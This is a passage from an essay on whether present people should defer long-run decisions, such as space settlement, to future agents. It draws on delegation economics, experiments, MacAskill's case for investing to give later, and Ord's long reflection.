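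Suffering can be easy to create and still be rare if nobody wants it and nothing useful produces it. DiGiovanni's asymmetry is therefore most worrying when suffering is a by-product of something successors want, as with the digital workers.

### Dividing resources and trading

So far successors have all had the same mixture of aims. They might instead disagree with one another, with some of them sharing our reflected preferences completely. Suppose value is a product within each star system and a sum across systems. Two-thirds overlap then has very different results depending on how successors' values are distributed:

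| Successors' values | Share secured if value within a system is a sum | Share secured if it is a product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone pursues two of our three goods | 67% | 0% |
| Two thirds of them pursue all three and the rest pursue none, each with an equal share of systems | 67% | 67% |

Fragile value is therefore less of a problem if some people keep the whole set of values and control resources of their own.

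Trade could give people who share our values more than a proportionate share of the value. Suppose we value nearby stars at 80 and distant galaxies at 20, perhaps because we want connected societies, while another group values them at 20 and 80 because it only wants room for computers. If people with our values control half of each, they get 50. If they swap their distant galaxies for the other group's nearby stars, both sides get 80. Forethought considers something like this the most likely route to a mostly-great future if the target is narrow: some people reach the right view and the rest trade or compromise with them, but only under the right conditions. A narrow target can still be reached, just as people build aeroplanes even though very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine. MacAskill once thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1%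 of what it could be. Partly because of such arguments, he now puts it at 5–10%.

The example shows several conditions for trade. Somebody with our values has to hold enough power to have something to offer, because a single group that controls everything has no need to bargain. The two sides must also want different things, since groups that value every star in the same proportions have nothing to swap. Agreements have to last, which is difficult if the parties end up thousands of light years apart. The value must also be divisible. If we would, on reflection, think that a single world of slaves ruined the rest of the galaxy, a good share of the other worlds would be worth little to us, and we would have to persuade the other group to free its slaves as part of the deal.

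Threats could undo these gains. Suppose the other group can create suffering that people with our values regard as a loss of 60 units, while losing only 2 units itself. It could demand 50 units for not doing so. If our side gives in, it falls from 80 to 30. If it refuses and the other group carries out the threat, it falls to 20. Either result is worse than the 50 it had before any dealings. The danger is greatest for suffering-focused views, because pain is simple and may take few resources to produce. A threat is worth making only if the victim is likely to give in, so a firm policy of refusal would help, as would laws that punished threats. But the first attempts might still cause terrible harm.

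Present people can't take part in these bargains, so we would depend on future agents who shared our reflected preferences to bargain for us. A planner who expects value to be fragile should therefore care less about the average overlap and more about whether a minority with the full set of values will survive and keep some power. If such a minority does, and trade works well, half of the power could bring 80% of the value.

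### When our own values are incomplete too

Steep loss looks like an argument against deferring only if we compare successors with an ideal version of ourselves. The actual alternative is a choice by present people, who may also have left something out. Suppose there are five components of value, and each group has a certain chance of including each one, independently of the others. If value is a sum, the share a group can expect is simply that chance. If value is a product, the group needs all five, so the expected share is the chance raised to the fifth power:

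| Chance of including each component | Expected share: sum | Expected share: product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successors 90%, present people 70% | 90% against 70% | 59% against 17% |
| Successors 50%, present people 70% | 50% against 70% | 3% against 17% |
| Successors 30%, present people 20% | 30% against 20% | 0.2% against 0.03% |

In each row, the group that is ahead on the sum is also ahead on the product, but the size of its lead changes. When successors are good judges, fragile value more than doubles the gain from deferring, from 20 percentage points to 42. When both groups are poor judges, it almost eliminates the gain. This weakens the argument of Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who defend deferring when overlap is modest and our own views are also unreliable. If value is a product, they may be right that successors' preferences are better than ours, but the choice would matter very little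 because either option would lose nearly all the value.

Uneven gaps can also reverse the order. If value is the sum of five components, successors who do perfectly on four and ignore the fifth achieve 80% of the possible value, while people who manage 60% on all five achieve only 60%. If value is the product of the components, the successors achieve nothing and the others achieve about 8%. A planner who suspects that value is fragile should therefore look for the component that successors are most likely to drop altogether, even if they seem wiser than us about everything else.

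Whether to defer also depends on whether the next people to decide will have to settle the matter. Suppose present people have a 70% chance of including each component and the next generation only 50%, but a later and wiser generation would have 90%. The next generation might decide for itself or leave the question open for the later one. If value is a sum, we should defer only if the chance that it leaves the question open is above 50%. If value is a product, a chance above about 24% is enough, because so much depends on the final decision including nearly every component. When value is fragile in this way, fixing values early is dangerous whether we do it or the next generation does.

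## Handing over part of a decision

So far the planner has either decided everything now or left everything to future agents. But many decisions come in parts or degrees. Settling space, for example, involves choosing how many star systems to settle, how soon to leave, and what kinds of minds to create. The planner could rule out some options now and let future agents choose among the rest. Economists have studied similar problems for decades, usually with a manager who can limit the choices of a better-informed worker.

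### Setting a limit

Suppose the planner has to choose what share of the galaxy to settle, from 0 to 1. The share that is best by her reflected preferences is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. Future agents will know the best share, but they profit from settlement, so they will aim too high by a fixed amount, b. If b is 0.3 and the best share is 0.4, they will settle 0.7. (They can go above 1 by settling other galaxies.) Her loss is the square of the gap between the share they settle and the best share.

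If she decides now, she should choose 0.5, and her average loss is 1/12. If she defers completely, the agents always miss by b, so her loss is b². Full deferral is therefore better when b is below about 0.29.

She could instead let them settle any share up to a cap, c. They then miss by b whenever the best share is below c − b, and otherwise settle exactly c. Averaging over all the possible best shares gives:

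Average loss = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3

The loss is lowest when the cap, c, is 1 − b. Agents then reach the cap whenever the best share is between 1 − 2b and 1. The middle of that range is 1 − b, so the cap is what she would choose herself if she knew only that the best share was in that range. The loss with this cap is b² − (4/3)b³, which is lower than the loss from deciding now when b is below 0.5.

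| How far agents overshoot (b) | Loss if she decides now | Loss if she defers fully | Best cap | Loss with the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

When b is 0.3, successors agree too little to justify full deferral, but deferring with a cap is clearly better than deciding now. A cap adds little when b is 0.1, because successors then agree closely enough to need hardly any restraint.

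The economist Bengt Holmström proved that, in this setting, a single unbroken range of permitted choices does at least as well as any other list. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) give more general conditions under which a single range is best, and show that they hold when the two sides' preferences are close enough. When preferences differ more, the best list may have gaps.

The correlation here is perfect, and the disagreement is only about how much the agents want, which ρ didn't measure in the yes-or-no model. If the planner doesn't know in advance whether the agents will aim 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low, and both are equally likely, she can allow anything from 0.3 to 0.7. Agents who aim high never reach the floor and agents who aim low never reach the cap, so her average loss is still 0.054.

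Limits can also help against indifference. Suppose future agents are equally likely to choose the best share or an unrelated share anywhere from 0 to 1. Full deferral and deciding now then have the same average loss, 0.083. If she restricts the agents to the middle third of the range, her loss rises from 0 to 0.025 with the good agents but falls from 0.167 to 0.105 with the indifferent ones. Her average loss is then 0.065, lower than with full deferral or deciding now.

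### Ruling out one option

Some decisions have no natural scale, but a planner can still remove the most dangerous option. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) tested this with 466 participants in Amsterdam. A manager and a worker had to choose between projects A, B and C, and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of the situations, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, the manager would earn 120 points from A, 80 from B and 10 from C, while the worker would earn 10, 80 and 120. A manager who let the worker decide could first rule out any of the projects.

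If workers always choose what pays them most, the experiment's payoffs imply these average earnings for the manager:

| Chance that both want the same project | Worker may choose any project | Worker may choose A or B | Manager allows only A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 72.5 | 67.5 | 50 |
| 60% | 60 | 70 | 64 |
| 40% | 43.3 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

At 60%, as when b is 0.3, full deferral is worse than deciding alone, and limited deferral is better than both. When C is best for both sides, removing it means the manager earns 10 instead of 100. But removing it also prevents the worker from choosing C when that would hurt the manager, which workers with a free choice did in roughly 75–87% of such cases.

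The participants mostly followed this pattern. When managers had to delegate, they left all three projects open in 66% of choices at the highest level of agreement, 14% at the middle level and 13% at the lowest. They left exactly two open in 29%, 64% and 45% of choices, respectively. At the lowest level, they left the worker only one project in 42% of choices, although the payoffs favoured doing this every time.

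Managers delegated less often when they could keep control and ask the worker for advice, doing so in 37%, 35% and 29% of cases, from the highest level of agreement to the lowest. In later rounds, some managers had to choose between keeping control and delegating without limits. They delegated in only 15% of cases at the middle level of agreement and 6% at the lowest. So people who would reject full deferral may accept a limited version, though these managers had also had more practice by then.

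### Reluctance to give up control

People may also keep decisions that they would do better to hand over. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, studied this in an experiment with 504 participants, mostly students in Zurich. Each pair saw 36 cards. One lay face up and would pay both players 10 points. Among the others, one was best for the first player and one for the second, and each would pay that player 40 points. The remaining 33 paid nothing. Each player could pay for a chance to learn where the good cards were, and a larger payment bought a better chance. The first player began with the right to choose the card but could irrevocably give that right to the second player before either searched.

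The researchers varied how much the first player would earn from the second player's favourite card. When it paid her only 20 (weak agreement), standard theory predicted that she would never delegate. When it paid her 35 (strong agreement), theory predicted that she always would, because the second player would search harder if he had control and she would lose little if he chose his favourite card. First players actually delegated in 13.9% and 16.3% of rounds in the two versions with weak agreement, and in 35.5% and 42.7% in the two with strong agreement.

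Closer interests therefore made people more willing to delegate, but much less than theory predicted. With strong agreement, first players earned 30.4% and 44.5% more in the rounds in which they delegated. Because those who delegated might have differed from those who didn't, Fehr and colleagues also used first players' own expectations to estimate what they would have earned by delegating. By this estimate, 68% and 92% of the decisions to keep control were mistakes. Practice helped only partly, as first players in a 50-round version with a larger reward for delegating still delegated only 56.5% of the time over the last 25 rounds.

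Part of the explanation seems to be that people dislike being overruled. A first player who delegated sometimes found the good cards and then saw the second player choose a different one. This made her less likely to delegate in the next round, even though she earned no less than if she had found nothing and he had chosen the same card.

Present people may resent being overruled less when they consider leaving space settlement to the future, because they won't be alive to see their descendants do it. But they can resent it even when they only imagine it. A planner who is reluctant to defer shouldn't treat her reluctance as evidence that present and future preferences overlap little. She could ask whether she would still object if she expected the later decision to turn out just as well by her own standards.

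### Where the comparison with managers breaks down

We can't ask agents in the distant future for advice, as managers can ask workers, but this may matter less than it seems. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that delegating to a better-informed agent is better than asking for advice, provided the conflict of interest isn't too large compared with one's own uncertainty. Biased advisers have a reason to exaggerate, so a sensible listener can rely only on vague advice. In the galaxy example with b at 0.1, the most that future agents could credibly tell the planner is whether the best share is above or below 0.3. She would then choose 0.65 or 0.15, with an average loss of 0.031, compared with 0.010 if she let them decide.

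Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the person who delegates worse off unless the conflict is extreme. But Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof show that keeping control and taking advice can be better than any form of delegation in the game with three projects, where the degree of conflict depends on something only the worker knows.

Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, studies a principal who can share control over two linked activities with a better-informed agent. Sharing control can be best when the activities complement each other, partly because an agent who controls one of them communicates better about the other. If we controlled one part of space policy and our descendants controlled another, we wouldn't get this benefit, because they couldn't tell us anything.

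A cap also works only if the commitment to it lasts. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2004) examine a long-lived principal who deals with a series of short-lived agents. We are in the opposite position, because the agents who might ignore our limits will act after we die. Some of them, such as misaligned AI systems, would ignore any limit we set.

But deciding everything now also needs a lasting commitment, and probably a stronger one. Suppose b is 0.3. If we fixed the settled share at 0.5, our successors' average loss by their own standards would be about 0.173. If we only capped the share at 0.7, their loss would be 0.072, so they would have less than half as much to gain from breaking the rule. A modest cap may therefore survive in futures where a complete decision would not.

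The most serious difficulty is that we would set the limit before we knew what was right. If successors really do aim 0.3 too high, a cap of 0.7 is never worse than full deferral, whatever the best share turns out to be. But if they have exactly our reflected preferences, the cap causes an average loss of 0.009, where full deferral would cause none. That loss is small because the model penalises small gaps lightly. On a view that values every happy star system equally, a permanent cap of 0.7 might forfeit 30% of the possible value. The cap would then be a form of lock-in, which deferring was meant to avoid.

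A planner who is unsure of her successors' bias may not need a complicated rule. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows that a single cap for every kind of agent is best if the planner is sufficiently averse to large losses. But she still has to choose the cap, and her choice may reflect the same moral mistakes that gave her a reason to defer.

She could allow later people to raise the limit, or make it expire unless they renew it. Either option makes a permanent mistake less likely, but also makes it easier for successors who want to settle too much to escape the limit. A delay between voting to remove the limit and acting on the vote might help by giving opponents time to respond. Another option is to restrict only what is wrong on almost every moral view she takes seriously. A rule against creating minds in constant agony is much less likely to need correcting than a rule about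 how many stars to settle.

### Money for later altruists

Donors can easily hand over part of a decision about money, because they can divide the money and attach conditions to it. MacAskill (2020) argues in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that altruists who care equally about people at all times should generally invest their resources and pass them to younger people who share their values. Civilisation might last for billions of years, so a delay of a few centuries would sacrifice only a tiny part of the future. At a 5% real return, $1 would grow to about $17,000 in 200 years.

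Later people may also spend the money better. If we have a 60% chance of using a resource well, someone else has an 80% chance, and the right use is worth 1 unit, passing it on gains 0.2 units on average. MacAskill gives the example of a well-educated European in 1600, who knew little science, regarded slavery as just and could hardly have imagined how long the future might be. We would want that person to leave money to us instead of spending it. MacAskill expects our descendants to have similar advantages over us.

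The 80% has to be the chance that the decision is good by our standards. Suppose a later altruist has a 95% chance of knowing what we would want on reflection, but only a 60% chance of caring about it. If she would otherwise spend the money on something worthless to us, her overall chance of using it well is 57%, slightly below our own chance.

MacAskill describes an economic model by Philip Trammell, a researcher on the timing of philanthropy, in which the good done at any time depends on the amount spent, how quickly the benefits of extra spending diminish, and how good the opportunities are. The model treats the yearly risk of extinction or lock-in like a discount rate, because money saved for later may never do any good. Value drift can enter the calculation in the same way, as a yearly loss of overlap between the people who hold the money and our reflected preferences. If we count only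 the share of spending that serves those preferences and treat the rest as neutral, one dollar invested at 5% for 200 years is worth:

| Overlap lost each year | Overlap left after 200 years | Value of one dollar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | about 17,000 |
| 1% | 13% | about 2,300 |
| 2% | 1.8% | about 300 |
| 5% | 0.004% | about 0.61 |

If agreement shrinks by 1% a year, hardly any of it remains by the end, but the gift is still worth thousands of times as much as spending the dollar today. Growth can make up for a lot of drift, as long as the drift is slower than the growth. In this example, the two cancel out when agreement shrinks by about 4.8% a year.

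Uncertainty about the rate of drift favours investing. If the yearly loss is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the expected value of the dollar is about 1,160, compared with about 39 if the loss is certain to be 3%. Most of that 1,160 comes from the possibility that drift is slow, so a donor might reasonably invest even if she thinks her heirs will probably abandon her values.

These figures assume that a dollar in 200 years will do as much good as a dollar now. That may be roughly right for buying something useful at a stable price, but money spent to influence a contested decision has to compete with everyone else's. MacAskill estimates that if returns exceed world economic growth by one percentage point, an investment's share of the world economy will grow about sevenfold in 200 years. This smaller multiplier is probably the relevant one for someone who wants to affect whether humanity settles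 space, and a 1% yearly loss of overlap would cancel the gain.

Even then she might leave some money to the future. Suppose the good she can do with money is proportional to the square root of the amount, so each extra dollar does less than the one before. If her money's share of the economy grows sevenfold and there is a 13% chance that her heirs still hold her values, she should invest about 12% and spend the rest now. That does about 6% more good than spending it all now, and nearly three times as much as investing it all.

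She could also attach conditions, which work like the limits in the galaxy example. But an altruist in 1600 might have required his heirs to spend everything on suppressing heresy, and they could have done great harm by following his instructions perfectly. He would have done better to forbid a few clear abuses and leave the purpose broad. We should expect some of our own instructions to look as bad to our descendants.

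### Whether now is the time to spend

MacAskill accepts that unusually good opportunities today could outweigh the advantages of waiting. The present is unusual because humanity still lives on one planet, the economy is growing exceptionally fast, and we may soon develop technologies that could kill everyone or lock in somebody's values. He thinks these facts make our time influential, but probably not the most influential. He argues that it would be very surprising if we, among all the people who might ever live, could do the most good with a given amount of resources. He also argues that people's ability to do good by spending directly has risen as knowledge has grown, so it will probably keep rising.

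Mogensen (2022) disputes both arguments in *The hinge of history hypothesis*. The first assumes that an astronomical number of people will live after us. Those who think our time is decisive often think so because humanity may die out soon, in which case there won't be many later people to compare ourselves with. Even a 10% chance that the present generation is the last makes it vastly less surprising that we would be among the most influential people alive now or in the future. That chance also means that saving for later could be a mistake, since there may be nobody left to spend the money.

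He replies to the second argument that a donor has to compare spending now with investing now. If the good done by spending has risen over the centuries, the good done by investing may have risen just as fast. Suppose a dollar would have done 1 unit of good in 1920 and would do 3 units today, whether spent or invested. Then the rise is no reason to prefer investing.

This is a fair objection to inferring too much from the trend. But if money grows and opportunities keep improving, investing should normally do more good than spending, unless something is lost along the way, for example to theft, taxes, war or value drift. If investing and spending have really stayed equally good, drift may be part of the reason, and MacAskill's case depends on whether today's altruists can prevent it better than earlier ones did.

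Mogensen also finds the line between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment, but he seems to count changing a society's values as direct spending. A donor who worries about drift needs to consider both. She might face a yearly loss of 1% and be able to halve it by using half of her money now to support people who would continue careful moral reflection. For each dollar she started with, the remaining 50 cents would then be worth about $3,200 after 200 years, compared with $2,300 if she kept the full dollar and the loss stayed at 1%.

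MacAskill doesn't think this reasoning justifies waiting for ever. Our understanding will eventually improve more slowly, and each generation that waits leaves less of the future to influence, so at some point further delay will do more harm than good. But the people who hold the money then will have to recognise this, and they may enjoy controlling a large fund too much to spend it.

### A long period of reflection

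The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and then spend a long time considering what kind of future it wants before doing anything irreversible. He calls this period the long reflection. His proposal is a form of partial deferral, because we would decide now that nobody should take certain steps yet and leave later people to decide whether to take them.

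We would lose little by waiting if civilisation lasts as long as it might, since 10,000 years is only a hundred-thousandth of a billion years. MacAskill thinks growth could slow and we may stay mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years anyway, so waiting might not require much restraint at first.

A pause could also leave a lot of room for development. Light crosses the full width of the asteroid belt in about an hour, but takes more than four years to reach the nearest other star and 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. People could therefore settle the solar system and still argue with one another, share discoveries and correct mistakes. Only departures for other stars would have to wait, which would be much easier to accept than a ban on leaving Earth.

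Enforcing the pause would still be difficult. A group that left early could claim resources that everyone else had agreed not to touch, and others might then leave to avoid falling behind. An authority strong enough to stop every such group might be able to impose its own values permanently, so the attempt to avoid lock-in could cause it.

A small yearly risk of failure also adds up. A pause with a 0.1% chance of breaking down each year has only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Suppose that without a pause, our successors would overshoot by 0.3 under a cap that holds, for a loss of 0.054. A successful pause would reduce the overshoot to 0.1 and the loss to 0.009. If the pause failed, the people who broke it would overshoot by 0.5 and ignore the cap, for a loss of 0.25. The pause would then be worth attempting only if its total chance of failure was below about 19%. At 0.1% a year, the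 total chance of failure would pass 19% after about two centuries.

The pause would also have to come after the danger of extinction had fallen. Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. If the risk stayed that high for ten centuries, humanity would have only a 16% chance of avoiding one.

It is also unclear who would do the reflecting, or how anyone would know when it was finished. If people's views drift apart as they think longer, they might never agree, and those tired of waiting could declare the matter settled. Reflection might also go badly if a powerful group controlled what people read or which AI advisers they consulted. During the pause, animals and perhaps digital minds would go on suffering in ways that a faster decision might have ended.

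Shorter pauses avoid some of these problems. Governments could agree to delay interstellar launches for 50 years and then decide whether to renew the agreement. Each generation would have to commit to less, and no single authority would have to last for thousands of years. But people who wanted to leave could try to end the pause at every renewal vote, and they would need to win only once.
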